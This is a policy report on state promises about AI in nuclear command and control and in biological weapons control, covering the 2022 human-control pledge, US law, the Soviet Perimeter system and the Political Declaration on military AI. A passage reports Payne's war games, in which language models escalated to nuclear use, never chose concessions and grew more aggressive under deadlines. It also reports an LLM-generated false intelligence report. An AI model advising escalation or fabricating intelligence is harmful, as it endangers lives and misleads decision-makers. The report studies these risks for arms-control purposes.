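# International declarations on AI in nuclear command and biological weapons: what states have promised and what can be checked

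## Nuclear command, biological weapons and the kinds of promise states make

Since 2022, governments have made several public promises about artificial intelligence (AI) and weapons of mass destruction. Some state that humans, not software, must control the use of nuclear weapons. Others state that AI must not help anyone make biological weapons, which use living organisms or toxins to spread disease or poison. The promises take different forms, including a sentence in the White House's account of a meeting with China's president and a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly. Almost all of them rest on trust. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) points out that no legal framework binds the states that have nuclear weapons to keep a "human in the loop", and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors.

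Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five of them as "nuclear-weapon states": the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. It does not recognise the other four, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for every party.

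### From warning to launch

The nuclear promises concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The American version is by far the best documented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it comprises about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and maintaining and renewing it will cost an estimated $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. Much of it dates from the Cold War, so renewing it will also bring in new software. The whole system has to satisfy what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" rule, under which a presidential order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one. These requirements conflict because every lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also jam during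 an authorised one.

*U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey 2024, written in 2019) lists the steps in order: detect and characterise the attack, bring the president and senior advisers into a conference, send an authenticated order, and keep control of the surviving forces. To see where AI comes in, it helps to divide these steps slightly further, into early warning, assessment, advice, decision, transmission and execution.

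Infrared satellites detect a missile's exhaust within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight. An intercontinental missile arrives in less than thirty minutes, which leaves little time to decide how to respond. Early warning has long used automation. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, explain that software compares incoming signals with preset thresholds and automatically raises an alert when a reading exceeds them. Machine learning is a newer addition. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi also describes proposals to compare suspected launches with the heat signatures of known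 missiles, and to identify sensors that have started to fail, since technical faults caused several past false alarms.

Next, somebody has to work out whether the signal means an attack. The American safeguard, called "dual phenomenology", requires a warning to rest on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually an infrared satellite and a radar. The same glitch is unlikely to cause a false reading in both. Algorithms already merge the feeds and characterise the threat, and Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do more of this merging, faster. That could reduce false alarms, but it could also weaken the safeguard if a single model combines both streams before any person sees them separately.

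Assessment draws on written intelligence as well as on sensors, and AI is in everyday use for written intelligence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military had begun planning against the ship. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate the report, and the plan was to intercept the vessel by force. Biddle's claim that this nearly started a war is an opinion writer's, and the episode did not involve NC3. However, the error spread even though people were in the loop throughout.

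Leaders get advice in a conference with people who can explain the situation and the options. Saltini and colleagues list software that already tracks the readiness of nuclear forces automatically, and other software that sets out options and their consequences when time is short. They expect AI to later recommend courses of action and support "adaptive targeting", in which a system keeps generating and re-ranking possible strikes as intelligence arrives. AI can also enter nuclear command through systems built for conventional warfare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for connecting command across all its forces, which relies on AI to organise incoming information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with this system.

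In practically every nuclear-armed state, the decision to launch nuclear weapons belongs to a single head of state, as Wellerstein (2020) observes. India and Pakistan give it to councils chaired by their prime ministers. Governments have been more willing to rule AI out of this decision than out of any other step, but Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that they have made no formal commitments to renounce AI launch decisions.

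*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which automated part of nuclear command. It watched for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer on duty. A person still had to act, but not the one the state had chosen to make the decision. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs something similar to deter a surprise attack. Schwartz and Horowitz also gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with nuclear attack if they help. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A state that promises human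 control is therefore giving up something that might be useful to it, at least in a standoff.

Once a leader has decided, command posts send the forces a coded order, an "emergency action message", over phone lines, undersea cables, aircraft and satellites. Software already composes these messages and generates the authenticated signals after the human decision. Saltini and colleagues think AI could also route the message through a network that an enemy is jamming or destroying, which people cannot do fast enough. Finally, crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers carry out the order. Few proposals would use AI at this stage. In the defence act for 2025, the US Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision.

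Governments classify most of the planned AI, so it is hard to establish how much is already in place. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration has begun, but their evidence is indirect. They rely mainly on testimony in which the then head of US Strategic Command called AI "central" to modernising NC3, and on agreements under which government nuclear laboratories test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests do not show that the models have been installed in warning centres. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continues. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* says only that AI is "potentially" in use. The Nuclear Threat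 Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* is more definite, and lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among AI's existing uses across the nuclear enterprise.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces. AI that the military adopts for conventional war can therefore inform a nuclear decision even if no one chose to put AI into NC3. The public knows even less about other countries' systems. Saltini and colleagues describe China's as simpler and free of Cold War hardware, which would make new technology easier to add.

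### Two kinds of AI in biology

General language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, including textbooks and scientific papers. They can explain a technique, suggest why an experiment failed, plan a project and, working as agents, carry out the computer-based parts of it. Someone who wanted to cause harm could use such a model as an adviser. The worry is mostly about people with little training, who could get from it some of the know-how that would otherwise take them years to learn or require help from colleagues. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with the AI system than without it.

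Biological design tools learn instead from DNA and protein sequences and the measured shapes of molecules. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Other tools propose new sequences that should have a property the user wants. These tools have mostly been for experts, and their output is a design that somebody must still make and test in a laboratory. The worry is that skilled people could use them to attempt things they could not before. The two concerns have begun to merge, since a language model working as an agent can run a design tool for a user who would not know how.

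The two kinds of system also have different developers. A handful of companies run the strongest language models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a model. They lose most of that control once anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Design tools often come from university groups, which tend to publish them openly. A government's promise to keep AI away from biological weapons therefore concerns the conduct of companies, academics and unknown individuals, unlike a promise of human control of nuclear weapons, which concerns the government's own equipment.

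Dual use is also a severe problem in biology, because nearly all the knowledge, equipment and software in a biology laboratory can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. Banning the capability would also ban its medical uses, so the BWC's prohibitions depend largely on purpose. The problem is milder in nuclear command, where software for combining radar and satellite data looks much the same whether it serves a missile-defence battery or a nuclear warning centre. Diplomats and researchers have nonetheless put AI on the agenda for biological weapons control. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, counts AI-enabled risks among the threats that measures to strengthen the convention must cover.

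### The ladder of instruments

States can make the same promise in forms that carry very different weight. The five lighter forms in the table are normally political commitments, which are public promises that create no legal duty or penalty.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a breach costs | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy | The government that announces it | Embarrassment, perhaps trouble at home | It announces a new policy or stops repeating the old one |
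| Leaders' readout | The leaders who met, as far as their accounts agree | Friction with the other leader | A successor need do nothing |
| Joint political declaration | The states that endorse it | Criticism from the other endorsers | It withdraws its endorsement or lets it lapse |
| General Assembly resolution | No state in law; the text recommends | Criticism, mainly from states that voted in favour | It has nothing to leave, and can vote against the next text |
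| Consensus conference document | All the states taking part, politically | Complaints at the next conference | It disowns the text or blocks its renewal |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it, in law | Legal responsibility; other parties may suspend their own duties or impose sanctions | It gives formal notice, often three months |
| Treaty with inspections | The same states, which must also admit inspectors | The same, with evidence to support the accusation | It gives formal notice, and the loss of inspections warns the others |

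A government can make or drop a unilateral policy quickly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Any later administration can change that policy. The sentence that Congress put into the defence act for 2025 is harder to remove, because that takes another act, but no foreign government can invoke it. However, the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had legally bound itself by publicly declaring an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. The court looked for an intention to be bound, and governments without that intention are careful not to suggest it.

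A readout is one government's published summary of a meeting between leaders, which the other side does not have to approve. Two readouts of the same meeting can differ, leaving it unclear what either side promised. A joint declaration has a common text, but the states whose behaviour matters most can decline to join it.

Consensus documents have the opposite weakness, because any one party can block the text. According to Perry World House, the 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Adoption would not have guaranteed much either. In 2000 the NPT's parties agreed by consensus to preserve and strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between Washington and Moscow. The United States left that treaty two years later, with proper notice, and the 2000 document provided no remedy.

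Treaties are legally binding, but both the NPT and the BWC let a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A party to the BWC that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto action. Inspections can provide evidence for an accusation. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, the two sides exchanged data on their forces and could each make up to eighteen inspections a year to check it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

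A promise low on the ladder can still be valuable. A state may keep an informal promise for decades because keeping it suits the state anyway, and few governments want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war against their wishes. Perry World House argues that the treaty model used by two superpowers is unlikely to work among three nuclear peers, and that informal measures on AI have a better chance. Relying on informal measures is reasonable for promises that are easy to keep, but less so for promises that a state might want to break in secret. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey gives some reason to think that a promise to keep human control could become one that states want to break in a crisis.

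### Four questions for every case

A promise of human control over "the decision" to use nuclear weapons covers one of the six steps of NC3. The American wording of 2022, which includes "informing and executing" the decision, extends from warning to launch. Even this wider wording leaves a good deal open. The Nuclear Threat Initiative objects that it is unclear what meaningful human control means when leaders rely on assessments produced by AI, or when AI has shortened the time available so much that they have to rely on them.

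An account of who made a promise has to include who refused, and whether those who agreed control what the promise covers. A declaration on biological misuse that a hundred governments endorse may depend on a few companies that did not sign it.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a state is keeping a commitment, through inspection, monitoring or exchange of data. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers suspicion without proving compliance, such as the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. An exchange of data can be either. The data exchanged under New START counted as verification because inspectors could check it on site, but the annual reports that BWC parties send one another build confidence at most, because nobody has the right to check them.

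A promise can lead to a law, a budget line, a follow-up meeting or a stronger text, or it can disappear from the next version of the same document. Because there is so little verification, what a government does after signing is often the best evidence of how seriously it meant the promise.

### The cases by date

- August 2022: the United States, Britain and France pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use.
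- December 2022: the BWC's parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention.
- February 2023: the United States launches its Political Declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague.
- November 2023: the first of the international AI summits meets at Bletchley Park in England.
- April 2024: the US government issues a framework for synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on orders and customers.
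- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; later statements by the two countries' leaders run to Shenzhen in 2026.
- September 2025: President Donald Trump proposes using AI to verify the BWC.
- December 2025: the UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI in nuclear command.
- May 2026: the NPT review conference ends without an agreed document.

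## The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control

On 29 July 2022, three days before the NPT's review conference opened in New York, three of the five nuclear-weapon states submitted a short working paper on how such states should behave. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...". They described this as "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account the promise did not change what they were already doing.

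The paper does not mention AI. The promise covers automation of any kind, from a Cold War alarm threshold to a language model. That should keep it from going out of date, but the three governments did not say how they would apply it to machine learning. The promise is the seventh of nine measures that they thought the conference might endorse, and two of the others are relevant to it. In one, the three states said they would keep procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and weigh their options. In the other, they said they would keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations.

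The conference endorsed none of this, because Russia blocked the final document over its passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Russia was also unlikely to sign the working paper, because the three allies condemned the invasion of Ukraine in its first paragraph. The pledge therefore remains a political commitment by three states.

### The American versions

In October 2022 the US Department of Defense made almost the same promise in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, but with a human "in the loop" instead of "human control and involvement". The joint version requires slightly more, at least on paper, because a person can take part in a process without being able to direct or stop it. It also covers any decision about nuclear use, which could include changing targets in the middle of a war, whereas the American version covers the president's decisions to "initiate and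 terminate" nuclear use.

The Department put its sentence on human control at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches. It argued there that American forces can survive a first attack, so the president does not have to launch while enemy missiles are still in the air, although the United States keeps the ability to do so. In the scenarios it considered most plausible, the president would have time for "full deliberation". A human in the loop is most useful in those scenarios. With only minutes to respond to an apparent attack, that person would have little to go on except what the warning system reported.

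In October 2024 the Biden White House turned the promise into a rule about AI, prohibiting government agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. *The End of the Loop*, a law article (DiNapoli, 2026), describes the rule in the present tense, as part of American nuclear policy. Like the posture review, however, the rule is executive policy that a president can withdraw.

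The US Congress promised less than the three states did in 2022. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the yearly defence authorisation act, it declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It listed these safeguards as the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of positive human actions "in execution of" the president's decisions, leaving out the pledge's word "informing". In the first half of the section, Congress welcomed AI in early-warning networks, strategic communications and planning.

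Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, reads section 1638 the same way in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, as allowing AI in early warning and communications while people keep the final authorisation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists the section among laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions". That is too strong for a statement of policy about what AI "should not" do, with no penalty attached.

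| Text | Informing the decision | Executing the decision | Refers to AI | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state working paper, July 2022 | Covered | Covered | No | Each government for itself |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Covered | Covered | Not in the pledge | The US executive |
| White House rule, October 2024 | Covered | Covered | Yes | The president |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Yes | Congress, by a new act |

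Meanwhile the American military has been using more AI in the work that informs decisions. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they analyse and interpret "vast data streams". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the remark. Using AI this way is compatible with the pledge as long as people stay involved, but none of the four texts specifies how involved they have to be.

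Military writers usually distinguish three arrangements. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval, a system with a human on the loop goes ahead unless a person stops it, and a system with the human out of the loop acts alone. DiNapoli quotes a description of one system that can work in all three ways, "depending on the preference of the operator", so a state could keep or break its promise with the same equipment by changing a setting. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that states had no shared understanding of these terms or of "human control" itself. In a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp urged the United States to set out its policies more clearly, and two years later they still thought the American commitment needed much more work.

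### The other nuclear-armed states

A few weeks before the working paper, Britain promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems might use. "Political control" emphasises the prime minister's authority and covers less of the command chain than the working paper's "informing and executing". China joined the United States in a statement on human control in 2024.

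*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) identifies Russia as the only nuclear-weapon state without such a commitment. But in January 2022 Russia joined the other four in declaring that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five states also promised to strengthen their measures against unauthorised or unintended use. A state could keep that promise with a highly automated system if the system did what its leaders intended.

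The positions of the four nuclear-armed states that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states are harder to establish. Schwartz and Horowitz do not name any of them among the states that have made a pledge, but their list gives examples and may be incomplete. India and Pakistan leave the launch decision to councils of people, but this is a procedure, not a public promise about software. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it would be difficult for it to publish a policy on how it controls them. North Korea has come closest to announcing the opposite of the pledge. Its law on nuclear forces of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. That could mean orders given to officers in advance rather than a computerised system, but it is the kind of arrangement that the three Western states promised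 to avoid.

The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, which handed launch authority to a duty officer if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz add that someone had to switch it on first, that it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for explosions, and that it treated a lost communications link as evidence that the leaders were dead. On its current status, they say only that it "may still be active in some form".

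Perimeter is a useful test of a pledge's wording. A human being would have launched the missiles, so Russia could run such a system and truthfully announce that people decide on nuclear use. Russia would find it harder to adopt the three Western states' text, which also keeps humans in control of actions critical to informing the decision. Those actions include establishing that the country is under nuclear attack and that its leaders are dead, and in Perimeter software did both. Perimeter also followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so a promise limited to AI might not have covered it.

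### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a nuclear warning also comes from the Soviet Union. On 26 September 1983 an early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles after its satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors as an attack. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new and that ground radar showed nothing. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation at once.

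If the Soviet Union had made the Western pledge and owned today's software, the pledge would have allowed a program to compare the flashes with the heat signatures of known missiles and show Petrov how likely a launch was. It would also have allowed a program to check the satellites for faults. With either program, an officer would still have decided what to report. The programs might have made that decision easier, but the reflections had looked enough like launches to fool the software of the time. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the understanding of the political and military situation needed to decide whether it is a real threat. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles drew on that kind of understanding.

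The pledge would have barred a program from reporting a confirmed attack directly to the leadership unless an officer checked the report first. Few actions are more critical to "informing" a decision than telling a leader that the country is under attack. The pledge would also have barred software from passing launch authority down the chain of command, as Perimeter did, or from sending the launch order.

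Software that filters out false missile tracks, of the kind Northrop Grumman has worked on for the Space Force, is a harder case. If such a filter had discarded the five flashes before Petrov saw them, there would have been no alarm, but in an actual attack it could hide real missiles. A government could argue that people control the filter because they set its rules and can inspect what it removed, and nothing in the working paper contradicts that. A critic could answer that no person was involved when the filter removed the tracks. Which of them is right depends on what "critical" means, which the three states did not define.

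Software that merges intelligence sources could also hide disagreements between them. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Petrov's doubt arose partly because the satellites and the radars disagreed. A program that turned both into a single score could have hidden that disagreement from him while leaving him formally in charge. The pledge would permit such a program, as well as one that ranked the options for retaliation and presented them to a leader.

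Section 1638's weaker wording would have allowed a computer to replace Petrov altogether, because nobody had yet made a decision that needed carrying out. A promise that people will make only the final decision would have allowed the same. "Informing" is therefore the most valuable word in the 2022 texts. But it ensures only that someone like Petrov is present. Petrov was useful because he had his own grounds for doubting the machine and was willing to act on them.

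### Whether people in the loop exercise judgement

Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies "automation bias", and the tendency to ignore a reliable machine "algorithm aversion". *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest test of both in a military setting. The study recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden.

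Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some or all of its identifying features obscured, and then gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described that adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

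Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time, those with a little switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Participants who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

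Switching is not an error in itself, because someone who has seen a blurred aircraft for seven seconds may be right to take advice. The 23% also covers rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so people presumably switched more often than that when the adviser disagreed. The shape of the curve is better evidence than the overall rate of switching. It suggests that a little training in AI could make officers more deferential than none at all, and that thorough training would help.

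It is less clear whether this applies to a warning centre. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from other people at this task. Nuclear warning crews, however, train for years, work in teams and know the consequences of a mistake. Some of this should make them more careful, in line with the result for skilled participants. But the order of events suggests the opposite, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer in Petrov's position sees the machine's warning first.

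As evidence from real operations, Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The organisation operating the missiles routinely defaulted to the automated settings. People were present in both cases, and the accidents show that a military can unintentionally teach its operators to defer to automated systems.

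Horowitz and Kahn studied how people respond to advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how language models behave in a nuclear crisis, which gives some idea of the advice they might offer. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from a 30-step scale that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one and disclosed this only to the side whose action had changed.

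At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed a lesser nuclear action to the top of the escalation ladder. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

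The finding most relevant to nuclear command is that GPT-5.2 escalated more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, crossing the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games, and it lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a date by which the crisis would be settled, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of them. A government that tested such a model in calm exercises without a deadline could conclude that it was a cautious adviser, then discover in a crisis with a deadline that it was not.

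Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The rules also gave players trying to win a reason to escalate, because territory moved towards whichever side took the more escalatory action in a turn. Some prompts added that the opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players in the same game for comparison, and people might also have used nuclear weapons freely when nobody could die. An earlier experiment that Payne cites, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, did compare language models with people, and found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

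Payne also writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and the games are not evidence that anyone has connected such a model to NC3. They are a reason to worry about models as advisers, a use that the pledge permits. The experiment most directly relevant to the pledge would give trained officers a model's recommendation in a simulated nuclear alert, and neither experiment did this.

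### Why a state might prefer automation

The case for human control has so far rested on avoiding mistakes, which every government wants to do. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz argued that a state might gain from giving up some control. They start from the premise that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The long-standing norm against nuclear use adds to the doubt.

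Strategists have often compared a nuclear standoff to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other can now avoid the crash. States can do something similar, such as putting forces on high alert, making threats in public or letting junior commanders launch, but in each case a person can still back out. An automated threat is closer to throwing away the steering wheel, because a computer will carry it out regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

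Perimeter was defensive, since it threatened retaliation for a nuclear attack that had already happened. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about offensive uses, in which a state seizes territory and relies on an automated threat to keep others from intervening. They therefore built their survey around a Russian invasion of Estonia.

Their August article reports the survey's result without qualification, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. *Delegating Destruction*, the journal article behind it, describes three preregistered experiments, one with British members of parliament and two with the British public, and calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". All the respondents were British, none was under threat, and the scenario they read told them that the automation was real.

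That last condition would be hard to meet. An automated threat works only if the adversary believes that the machine exists and that nobody can switch it off. But a government has strong reasons to keep a hidden off switch, as its adversary would suspect. If both sides automate, neither has an advantage, and both are less safe because neither can back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. They warn that hackers could trigger or disable them, and that the systems could act too fast for anyone to correct an error, as trading software did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market lost about a trillion dollars in minutes. AI Frontiers adds that an AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand enemies who feed it false data, which has proved very difficult, and that there are no data on nuclear wars to train it on. The lack of training data is a problem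 for systems that learn, but less so for a system like Perimeter, which needs only a few sensors and a rule.

Payne's games between language models raise doubts about whether credible threats work. After nuclear moves, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. When Claude played against itself, each side judged the other highly credible, and nuclear weapons were in use by the fourth turn. Language models are poor substitutes for frightened government leaders, but the games suggest that an adversary who believes a threat may escalate first.

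Even if the argument is doubtful as strategy, it can influence governments, because a leader needs only to think that automation might help. The three Western states gave up little in 2022, since they had no declared plans to automate a launch and described their promise as existing policy. A state that relies on nuclear threats to keep NATO out of its wars would give up more by making the same pledge. Even without building an automated system, it might benefit from uncertainty about whether it had one, and a public pledge of human control would reduce that uncertainty. Russia's silence is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with ordinary secrecy or reluctance to adopt a text that its adversaries wrote.

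## The Political Declaration on military AI and the summits on its responsible use

Less than seven months after the three allies made their nuclear pledge, the United States tried to turn it into a norm for every country. On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department published a draft declaration on how armed forces should use AI. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the declaration's twelve guidelines. The second repeats the nuclear pledge but changes "we will" to "States should".

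*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law at the end of October, found that the State Department had not yet announced any endorsers of the declaration. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that about thirty governments supported a revised text. The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures instead of the original's twelve guidelines, and it does not mention nuclear weapons.

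Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes the cut to the governments Washington was trying to recruit. Many did not want to endorse a rule on how states decide to use nuclear weapons, because they thought agreeing to constrain the weapons would legitimise them. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, give the same reason but cite Depp for it, so the explanation comes from one analyst, not the governments themselves. It is still plausible, because nearly all the endorsers are states without nuclear weapons.

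The cut had limited practical effect, because the United States, Britain and France were the only nuclear-armed states to endorse the Declaration, and they had already made the same promise in 2022. Depp points out that India, Pakistan and Israel had neither endorsed it nor made any statement about human control. But the United States lost the backing of dozens of other governments for its wording, which would have made it more awkward for China and Russia to refuse.

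### What else changed between February and November

| Subject | February 2023 draft | November 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Nothing |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care, without that phrase |
| Openness | States publish their principles for military AI | States "release appropriate information" on how they apply the measures |
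| Records of how a system was built | Auditable | Transparent to, and auditable by, the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Users understand what a system can and cannot do | The same, and training also reduces automation bias |
| Switching off | States build systems so that people can deactivate them | States have safeguards, with deactivation as an example |
| Exports | Endorsers discuss how to apply the principles to exports | Nothing |

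Depp considers nearly all the changes apart from the nuclear one either improvements or trivial. He sees the new wording on records as a firmer commitment to accountability because it requires transparency as well as auditing. But Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the measure does not give anyone outside a state's own defence establishment access to the records. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, worked on the text, so this is good evidence of what its drafters meant. The change may help a military understand its own systems without helping other governments check them.

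The February draft would have required an off switch. The November text is weaker, and a state could argue under it that it had chosen a different safeguard. This could matter for nuclear weapons, because an automated threat is most credible when nobody can stop it from being carried out.

The negotiators moved the commitment to continue discussions to the list of pledges at the end. Depp also writes that they removed it, which is incorrect.

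### What endorsers undertake

The first of the declaration's ten measures is that armed forces should adopt and implement its principles. They should also take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use AI lawfully, and senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications". Each system should have a well-defined use and be tested for that use throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should monitor it to check that its safety features have not degraded. People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits. The remaining measures concern unintended bias, appropriate care, record-keeping and safeguards against failure.

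The endorsing states then make six pledges, including to carry out the measures, keep meeting and recruit other states. None of this is legally binding, and Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration does not add to or change any state's duties under international law.

The ten measures apply to every kind of military AI, from payroll software to systems that merge intelligence, so they also cover AI in nuclear command. They go further than the nuclear pledge in one respect, because under them states should train officers who assess missile warnings, as Stanislav Petrov did, not to rely too heavily on AI. However, none of the measures requires a state to keep a human in that role.

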